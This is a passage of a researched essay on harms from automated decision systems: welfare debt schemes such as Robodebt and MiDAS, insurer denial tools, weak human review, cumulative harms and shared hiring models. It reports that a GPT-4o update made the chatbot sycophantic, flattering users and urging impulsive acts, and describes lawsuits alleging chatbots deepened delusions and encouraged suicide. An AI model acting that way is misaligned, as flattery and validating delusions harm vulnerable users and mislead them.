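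Some of this was deliberate deception. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission ruled on six people whom the Robodebt Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It cleared the other four of corruption. An agency with honest officials might have stopped Robodebt sooner.

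How the department handled appeals is more relevant to other systems, because it didn't require lying. People with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt, and directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers found no grounds for appeal. The department accepted the result in that case but kept using averaged tax data in others.

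The tribunal didn't publish decisions from its first tier, so other recipients couldn't cite Carney's reasoning, and the department didn't point later tribunal members to it. An appeal to the second tier would have made the case public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains, so the department could protect the scheme by not appealing the cases it lost. In May 2018, department lawyers noted in written advice on another lost case that an appeal would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the "whole approach".

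The department used much the same tactic in court. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and within a week the department had recalculated it. The Royal Commission concluded that the department wanted to avoid a ruling on averaging. The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income that November, after its Solicitor-General had advised against the practice and while a second woman's case was before the court.

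According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that individual challenges to debts could do nothing about a failure on this scale. It recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions that reach significant legal conclusions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Publication would have let later applicants read Carney's reasoning, but each would still have had to appeal, whereas an auditor could have acted on behalf of everyone affected.

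Even compensation has depended on individuals coming forward. A 2021 settlement provided about $112 million, and in June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a new one with a further $475 million for victims. The court's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they would get nothing unless they registered by 6 March 2026, though the court later accepted forms that arrived by mid-May. About 125,000 people registered, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. That is 29% of the 433,000 people against whom the government had asserted unlawful debts, although some of the others may not have been eligible.

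### Michigan: 44,000 findings that nobody appealed

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to process unemployment benefits. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context*, report that it replaced a 30-year-old computer system and 400 employees, and that the number of claims labelled fraudulent doubled. According to claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, the software sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and recorded fraud if no answer came within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

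The most commonly quoted error rate for MiDAS is 93%. It comes from an early, partial review of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. Dale (2023), then the director of the unemployment agency, was still citing it seven years later. But the state finished a much larger review in August 2017, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives lower figures:

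| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages come to about 44,000 reversed findings, or 70% of the cases reviewed. The people affected had not appealed any of them. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Without the review, nearly all the false findings would have stood, and the agency could have cited the low number of appeals as evidence that people accepted its decisions.

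In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat, so the agency's mistake was calling them frauds. That mistake still did a lot of damage, because the fraud finding triggered the penalty. The state began refunding more than $20.8 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, but they must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't document a €500 contribution might have to repay the whole €10,000. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. An administrative mistake could therefore leave a family with years of debt and a record of dishonesty.

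Software helped officials choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that was trained on past applications and gave each new one a risk score. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but had no information about why those scores were high. They could then keep demanding evidence until they found something missing.

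Many affected parents were never scored by the model, because the authority also pursued whole groups of customers of childcare agencies it suspected of fraud. The scandal is therefore weaker evidence about machine learning than people sometimes suggest. The strict repayment rule caused most of the financial harm, and the model influenced which parents suffered it.

Appeals failed for a different reason than in Australia. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost, and each loss confirmed the authority's account of them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own lawyers, also advised that year that it had acted wrongly and should pay, but her superiors didn't follow her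 advice. The government resigned after a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020.

### Medicaid: a correction without an error

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In July 2026, *I just wanted to give up* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026), an investigation for NPR and KFF Health News, reported that disabled people had lost their coverage because of computer errors. Marie Noon of Michigan, who has a rare inflammatory disease and has returned to work, applied in August 2025 for a form of Medicaid meant for disabled people with jobs.

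Michigan denied Noon Medicaid coverage. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* reports that the notice gave incorrect information about her income and stated that she wasn't disabled. Her attorney, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks the system overlooked her disability, which the state had on record, and therefore counted all of her earnings instead of half. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for medicines and won her coverage in January 2026.

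Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system for the state, found "no system anomalies causing routine denials", and the state was also unaware of any systemic problem. The public evidence can't settle the matter. Kolosova's explanation is plausible but comes from one side, and her organisation hears of only two or three similar denials a month. Enrolment of disabled people in Michigan's Medicaid fell by 10% over about four years, but the state attributes this to several other causes, including renewals after the pandemic.

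In September 2024 mental health organisations warned Michigan that its system was automatically moving disabled people into a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. The state asked Deloitte for a change, and since January 2025 the software has had to check every other kind of coverage before it approves that plan. The state acknowledged the change only after journalists asked, and said that it had made it "not to correct system errors". The state therefore has no recorded fault that would give it a reason to look for the people the software had put in the wrong plan.

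Other states have had similar problems. In a Florida lawsuit, a witness testified that Deloitte had fixed a defect affecting coverage for mothers after childbirth, but said "I don't know how many cases it impacted", according to KFF Health News. Lawyers there often got their clients' coverage back by contacting the Medicaid agency's general counsel directly, which didn't help people without lawyers. The number of people affected in Texas is known only because the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people from coverage, KFF Health News notes.

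### Health insurers: few appeals, many reversals

Private insurers cover more than half of Americans on Medicare, the programme for older people, through Medicare Advantage plans. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before treating a patient. The health research organisation KFF found that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed against only 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. The figures include denials that involved no automation, and insurers don't report separately on those that did.

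The four-fifths reversal rate among appeals doesn't show how many denials were wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and doctors often add missing documents when they do. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a random sample of denials from one week in 2019, and judged that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At 2023 volumes, that rate would still mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful denials a year. In Michigan, by contrast, 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong.

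In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023, patients' families allege that the insurer used a model called nH Predict to cut off nursing home care. The model uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a patient will need such care. The families allege an error rate of over 90%, but that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

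In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim depends on who made the decisions, because the insurer's documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would. The judge didn't decide whether the model had replaced the staff and doctors or whether any denial was wrong.

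### Why the type of software matters less than the procedure

Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote, and others rely on patterns in past data.

| System | How it produced the finding | What the record stated |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule: average the income | The person owes a debt |
| MiDAS | Mostly fixed rules for comparing records | The person committed fraud |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Learned risk score for selecting cases, then a strict repayment rule | The parent broke the conditions, perhaps on purpose |
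| Michigan Medicaid | Fixed eligibility rules | The applicant isn't disabled or earns too much |
| nH Predict (as alleged) | Prediction from earlier patients | The patient no longer needs nursing care |

These errors have different origins but are handled similarly. The organisation records its finding, the person has to challenge it, and a successful challenge changes only that person's file. A learned model makes the challenge harder, since even the official handling the case may not know why the model flagged the person. But a rule that people can read may still go unfixed. Robodebt lasted more than four years, although anybody could understand what was wrong with its averaging.

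### How a human reviewer can hide the system's part

Governments and insurers usually answer criticism of automation by pointing to a human who checks the results. But the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an accident involves automation, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over the technology. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include an airliner whose pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

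A caseworker who signs off on a computer's finding is in a similar position to the people in Elish's examples. If the finding proves false, the agency can call it the caseworker's mistake and retrain them. But in benefit systems, unlike in Elish's examples, the blame also often falls on the recipient, who has even less control than the caseworker.

In 2017, the minister added a manual check to Robodebt, to be done before the department calculated a debt by averaging, but staff were still applying an average that couldn't prove a debt. The Royal Commission accepted that he partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its public image and keep its basic features from scrutiny.

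Human reviewers may do little to prevent false fraud findings. Partway through a review of its past decisions, Michigan had reversed 6,872 fraud findings in which staff had taken part. In 72% of these, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). If a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight, averaging gives him wages of $500 in every week. He then appears to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits. An investigator who relied on the same average would have confirmed the error.

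Human review may still have helped. The state reversed 44% of the findings that involved an investigator and 85% of those that didn't. But the cases weren't assigned at random, and the ones that reached investigators may have had better evidence of fraud to begin with.

Sometimes the review barely takes place. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx software compares a patient's diagnosis with a fixed list of tests accepted for it, and the doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that patients have already had the treatment before their claims are reviewed. Even if so, each rejected claim still looked like a doctor's judgement. In March 2025 a federal judge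 in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to go ahead.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. The research he reviews suggests that people oversee algorithms poorly, because they tend to defer to the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Green argues that by promising oversight that doesn't work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and for vendors and agencies to shift responsibility onto front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

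Hiding the software's assessment from the reviewer, as the UK's welfare department does with its fraud-risk ratings, should make the reviewer less likely to defer to it. But an employee who doesn't know that a model selected the case can't mention the model in the file, so a later reader will see only a human decision.

### Would people have done better?

Defenders of these systems correctly point out that caseworkers also make mistakes and that some claimants do cheat. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, judges reversed or modified 41% of all the state unemployment agency's decisions that came before them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) lists charges against 162 people, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered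 in a later crackdown. Australia's Royal Commission, however, heard evidence that welfare fraud there was minuscule and criticised ministers for giving a different impression.

Fraud exists, so looking for it is justified, but the method used needs its own justification. Averaging would have missed the man in the earlier example who hid $600 a fortnight.

The point about human error is harder to answer, because a fair comparison has to include scale. Suppose staff send 20,000 debt notices a year and get 10% of them wrong, which makes 2,000 false debts. An automated system that sends 20,000 a week and gets 5% wrong would produce 52,000 false debts a year, 26 times as many. It would also find far more real debts, so the choice depends partly on how much harm a false debt does compared with an overpayment that nobody recovers. A fourfold penalty for fraud makes a false finding much more harmful.

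An agency could run an experiment to compare the accuracy of the automated process with that of trained staff. It would randomly assign a random sample of claimants, including people the system hadn't flagged, to either the automated process or staff who couldn't see the system's output. Independent reviewers would get pay records directly from employers to determine whether each claimant had been overpaid, so that a failure to respond wouldn't be treated as proof. They would count the false accusations and missed overpayments in both groups, and record how much time and money people had spent defending themselves.

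None of the agencies discussed here has published such a comparison. Michigan's review came closest, but it covered only findings made after the state began using MiDAS. If the state had also re-examined a few hundred fraud findings that staff made before October 2013, it would at least know how often staff were wrong without the software.

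## Harms that build up over time or across systems

Some harms build up over many events, so there is no single event to check, as there is with a false debt notice. A shopper pays slightly too much every week, a teenager talks to a chatbot every night for months, or a jobseeker applies to 30 employers that all use the same software. A reviewer who looks at one purchase, one conversation or one employer may correctly conclude that nothing serious happened there. The harm is visible only when the events are considered together, and usually nobody is responsible for doing that.

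### Losses below the threshold

Complaints offices often handle only events above a certain size, and most laws on reporting serious AI incidents set a similar threshold. Thresholds are sensible, since an office that investigated every 50-cent error would have little time for anything else. But staff who apply the threshold to each event separately, and never to the total, can miss a large harm made up of many small ones.

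Suppose a shop's pricing software overcharges a million customers by 50 cents a week, and the shop investigates only errors above $5. After a year, each customer has paid $26 too much, and the shop has collected an extra $26 million without investigating any of the overcharges. If the shop applied the same threshold to each customer's running total, every total would exceed it in the eleventh week.

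The legal scholar Sylvia Lu argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2025) that harms from algorithms are often so small and intangible that they add up without attracting a regulator's attention. Most of her examples concern rights rather than money. A company that collects many pieces of data about someone without permission may learn a great deal about their life, even if each piece reveals little. Repeated attempts to manipulate a person can also shape what they decide, though a single attempt may be harmless.

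Privacy losses can also grow faster than the number of intrusions. Suppose a company learns yes-or-no facts about an anonymous resident of a city of a million people, and each fact rules out half of the remaining candidates. The first fact leaves 500,000 people, the tenth leaves about 1,000, and the twentieth leaves about one ($2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million). A reviewer who judged each fact separately would approve all 20, although together they identify the resident. Real facts overlap and seldom split a population evenly, so the company would need more than 20, but the reviewer would make the same mistake.

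Lu compared the law in the United States, the European Union and Japan, and concluded that it either overlooks some kinds of algorithmic harm or ignores their cumulative effect. She calls for more individual rights, more disclosure duties, and impact assessments that cover the compounded harm. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that AI policies tend to target acute risks in a model, or in the organisation that uses it, rather than effects that spread through society. For example, speech recognition makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A tester can measure that gap, but the problem changes if courts use the software for transcripts and the errors enter the official record.

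Lu probably claims too much when she lists the 2021 attack on the US Capitol among the results of cumulative algorithmic harm. The attack had many causes, and the contribution of millions of small nudges is very hard to separate from the rest. A large total also doesn't always mean that anyone is badly hurt. Most of the shop's customers would hardly notice $26 a year, and the stronger complaint is that the shop took $26 million it had no right to. But small losses can badly hurt a poor household that loses money to its grocer, bank, insurer and landlord at the same time. A reviewer therefore needs two totals, one across everyone a system affects and one across everything that happens to the same person. A company can calculate the first from its own records, but it needs other companies' records to calculate the second.

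### What a single exchange leaves out

Many tests of chatbots work by sending a prompt, grading the answer and starting again with an empty memory. Suppose one answer in 1,000 encourages a user in a dangerous belief. A test with 1,000 prompts would find about one bad answer, and the developer might reasonably be pleased with a score of 99.9%. But someone who sends 20 messages a day for six months receives about 3,600 answers. If each has the same independent chance of being bad, the probability of getting at least one is

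$$1 - 0.999^{3600} \approx 0.97$$

A chatbot's bad answers probably aren't independent of each other. It responds to what came earlier in the conversation, and many chatbots also store details from previous ones. If a chatbot agreed in March that a user's neighbours were watching him, it may treat this as fact in April. The rate of bad answers could therefore rise with use, or it could fall as the chatbot learns what the user needs. A test that starts with an empty memory can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

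The 2026 position paper *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* attributes the weakness of such tests to three assumptions: that auditors can define harm outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that harm stays the same over time. It challenges the third with a hypothetical user who at first enjoys food suggestions based on her culture but later comes to see them as stereotyping. It also cites a study in which a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black Americans and *Little Women* to people with women's names. One such recommendation is trivial, but someone who asks for advice every day could receive hundreds of suggestions based on the same guess about who they are.

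The paper argues that relying on a personalised chatbot to learn what each user finds harmful would require users to keep correcting it and telling it private things, a burden that would fall most heavily on marginalised people. It proposes instead that users and communities be able to report harm as it happens during a conversation, and that auditors continue their work after release.

This would help with the stereotyped suggestions, but the paper deliberately covers only harms that users can identify and report. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that his neighbours are spies may value the conversations and see no reason to report them as harmful. To find such cases, an auditor would have to read long conversations, with the user's consent, or simulate them. Simulations can show whether the model drifts over thousands of messages, but not how a real person would react. The paper presents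 an argument but no measurements, so it can't establish how much harm the usual tests miss.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A well-documented failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

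OpenAI had several warnings before release, but its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked fine, and the few users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

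OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. It had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Managers gave more weight to good metrics than to a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The likely cause was a combination of small changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI staff tested it alone. One added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings made this worse because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Users who rate an answer as pleasant also can't tell what effect six months of such answers will have. In its first statement, which a user copied into the forum thread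 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Small trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, and a company tries it on 10,000 people. The company should expect a single case, which it could easily overlook or blame on something else. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the same rate, the update would seriously harm 50,000 of them.

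OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its monitoring and users' reactions had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems of personality, reliability or deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some users an optional early trial, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

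Monitoring caught this change quickly, probably because it was sudden and hundreds of millions of people could compare the new version with the old one. A model that became slightly more flattering every month might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI's account describes a fault in the model but no injury to anyone, and it doesn't estimate how many people acted on bad advice during those days. Any harm to particular users went unrecorded unless they came forward.

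### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Some families and users have sued, although their cases are not necessarily about the April update. In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of negligence. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek idea of living well, and "flourishing" in three sessions. If his account is right, a filter for dangerous words would not have flagged either word.

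In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026) appears to describe the same lawsuit.

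On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawsuits share lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble those that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had settled in August. The lawsuits are therefore not eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

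All of these are allegations. At the start of December 2026, KQED reported that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. The lawsuits have put the alleged harm on record in courts that can order a remedy, but whether ChatGPT caused it is still in dispute.

Causation is difficult to prove in such cases because a crisis can lead someone to use a chatbot more, just as heavier use can lead to a crisis. Under the counterfactual test, a court would have to ask what would have happened without the conversations, or with a chatbot that had responded properly. The software may have kept every word, which would give lawyers better evidence than they would have of a conversation between friends. A transcript can prove that the chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not that the delusion would otherwise have passed.

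Experiments can help show whether chatbots harm people in general, but not whether one caused a particular death. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Four weeks is also short compared with the months of use described in some complaints.

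Another objection is that many psychological effects fade. A conversation that leaves someone angry on Monday may have no effect by Friday. Fading limits how far an effect can build up, but it doesn't prevent the build-up. Suppose each day's conversation adds an amount $e$ to someone's distress, and a fraction $r$ of the distress carries over to the next day. With daily use, the total approaches

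$$e + er + er^2 + \dots = \frac{e}{1-r}$$

If half the effect carries over, the total levels off at twice the effect of one conversation. If 90% carries over, it levels off at ten times. A test that measures people only once, right after a single session, would give the same result in both cases. To estimate $r$, researchers would have to measure the same people again days later. The formula also applies only to reversible effects, and a person who calms down within a week may already have left a job or a marriage.

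### The same people turned away everywhere

Harm can also build up across organisations. When several employers use similar software, all of them may reject the same applicants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*, and define it as the extent to which particular people or groups get negative outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with.

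Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is $0.2^5$, or 0.00032, which comes to about 32 people. If all five use one model with the same settings, they reject the same 20,000 people.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
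| Error rate in each employer's audit | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | 67,232 | 20,000 |
| People whom all five reject | 32 | 20,000 |

An auditor who visited all five employers would find the same error rate at each one in both cases. Combining the employers' records, as some New York audits do, wouldn't help, because the auditor would still find 100,000 wrongful rejections in 500,000 applications. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would have to follow each applicant from one employer to the next.

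Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenisation by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share that independent mistakes would produce:

$$H = \frac{\text{observed share who fail everywhere}}{\text{product of the separate failure rates}}$$

When $H$ is 1, all the systems fail the same person only as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. In the example with the shared model, $H$ is 0.2/0.00032, or 625. Dividing by the rate expected from independent mistakes accounts for the systems' accuracy, since less accurate systems will all fail the same person more often even if they have nothing in common.

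Both columns of the table have the same number of wrongful rejections, so the case against sharing depends on how those rejections are distributed. A person with four wrongful rejections and one offer can still pay the rent. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that the difference between no job offers and one is usually much greater than between one and two.

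Sharing on this scale is plausible because few organisations build their own software. According to 2021 figures from the vendor HireVue, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 700 companies used its products, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used the same résumé-screening service. Customers of the same vendor may still choose different settings, so their decisions won't necessarily be identical.

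Buying from different vendors doesn't guarantee independent decisions either. Suppose the five employers use five different models that all make more mistakes on applicants with unusual careers. Each model wrongly rejects 92% of the 10,000 applicants in that group and 12% of the other 90,000, which is still 20% overall. All five models would then wrongly reject about 6,600 of the same people, roughly 200 times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

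### How similar the mistakes are

Toups and colleagues examined whether competing commercial systems fail on the same items. The systems recognised facial emotions, identified spoken commands or classified the mood of a text. The study used 11 sets of test data and records from 2020 to 2022, with three systems for each task. In every set, all three systems failed on the same item more often than chance would predict. In one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%.

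Competition did little to help the people in those recordings. When one system improved, on average only 10% of its gains were on items that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. In one year, Amazon's text system corrected 303 of its errors on a set of reviews, and in each case at least one competitor had already got the review right.

Systems may fail together simply because some items are harder than others. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They had no trouble, for example, labelling the faces that all the systems got wrong. But people make shared mistakes too. When the researchers compared AI models with dermatologists, the doctors' results were more homogeneous than the models'. However, the models agreed with each other more on images of darker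 skin, both when they were right and when they were wrong, while the doctors' agreement didn't depend on skin tone.

Large language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did the most accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

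Errors that models share affect reviews as well as applicants, because developers increasingly use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An auditor who uses one AI system to check another may miss the errors that the two share.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a more recent study of forecasting, supports this. It tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which could have inflated the correlations, and one of the models, GPT-4o, is now old.

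The measurement closest to hiring comes from *Monocultural Biases*, by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026). They had each of ten openly available models, from ten organisations, choose repeatedly between two invented job candidates in 76 occupations. They changed one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

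Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. If each model had rejected half the candidates independently, the rate would have been about 1.1%. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates who appeared to be over 45 and 14.5% for those who appeared to be under 35.

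Most of the increase in exclusion came from the models getting better at matching skills and experience to the job, not from bias. As they improved, they more often rated the same candidates as weaker. If ten competent recruiters would all turn down an applicant, the rejections are not necessarily mistakes. The gap between older and younger candidates is harder to defend, because the researchers gave them the same qualifications. However, the candidates were short invented profiles rather than full résumés, and the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for real applicants.

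### Fewer jobs, or different people without them?

Shared software may not reduce the number of people who find work. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however employers choose. With a shared ranking, the first employer takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and so on, so someone rejected by one employer can still be hired by another. The contrast between 32 and 20,000 people arises only if each employer accepts everyone above a fixed score, however many that is, which in effect means there are more jobs in the version with independent mistakes.

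This is a strong objection to using the figures to forecast unemployment, but it is weaker outside hiring. The number of sepsis cases a hospital misses isn't fixed, nor is the number of callers a bank's phone line misinterprets. Where one person's success doesn't take a place from someone else, shared mistakes can increase the number of people who fail everywhere.

Even in hiring, it matters whether the same people miss out every time. Suppose the 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs every year for five years. If the ten who miss out are effectively chosen at random each year, a given candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing out all five times. If every employer relies on one ranking that never changes, the same ten people miss out each year. Actual hiring falls somewhere between these two cases. Separate employers often want the same skills, but Hedden and Raghavan note that companies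 keep changing their algorithms and that some algorithms don't give the same answer twice.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who has developed the argument against systemic exclusion with several co-authors, proposes that employers add some randomness to their screening. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her reasoning, people shut out by a uniform system can reasonably reject it if an alternative that adds little burden would exclude fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the first screen is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. That seems right for a single application, but a person who is never interviewed never gets the practice or learns what to improve, as they partly concede.

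Shared systems also spread correct decisions. In the example with five employers, 80,000 qualified people are accepted everywhere under the shared model, compared with about 33,000 when mistakes are independent. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer hires one person, and found that a single shared model gave successful applicants jobs they liked better, because the strongest candidates got several offers and could choose. The shared model also helped people who had little time to apply. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when employers ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

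Employers did less well in the simulation. When they all used one randomly chosen model, they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had already proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each member. Separate assessments bring in separate information, so one employer may recognise a good candidate whom another has underrated. The later defence of monoculture, also by Raghavan, accepts the point but adds that a shared system could combine several algorithms and keep most of the benefit of separate assessments.

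A shared system is also easier to repair. If one vendor's model underrates older applicants, one correction helps them at every employer that uses it, whereas 50 separate tools would need 50 corrections. Hedden and Raghavan think discrimination would also be easier to detect, because all the results would come from a single ranking. But someone has to be able to see that the employers share the system. In the Workday lawsuit, identifying which applicants had dealt with employers that used the same features took a court order and an independent administrator.

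Raman and colleagues want AI providers to disclose whom they supply, or at least give outside researchers enough information to study it. Bone and colleagues argue that individual companies can hardly detect the problem and that central regulators should run standardised audits to measure how far different companies' biases coincide. A regulator could start without personal data by sending the same 1,000 invented job applications to every major screening tool and counting those that all the tools reject. The test would show which kinds of applicant are rejected by every tool, though not how employers use the scores.

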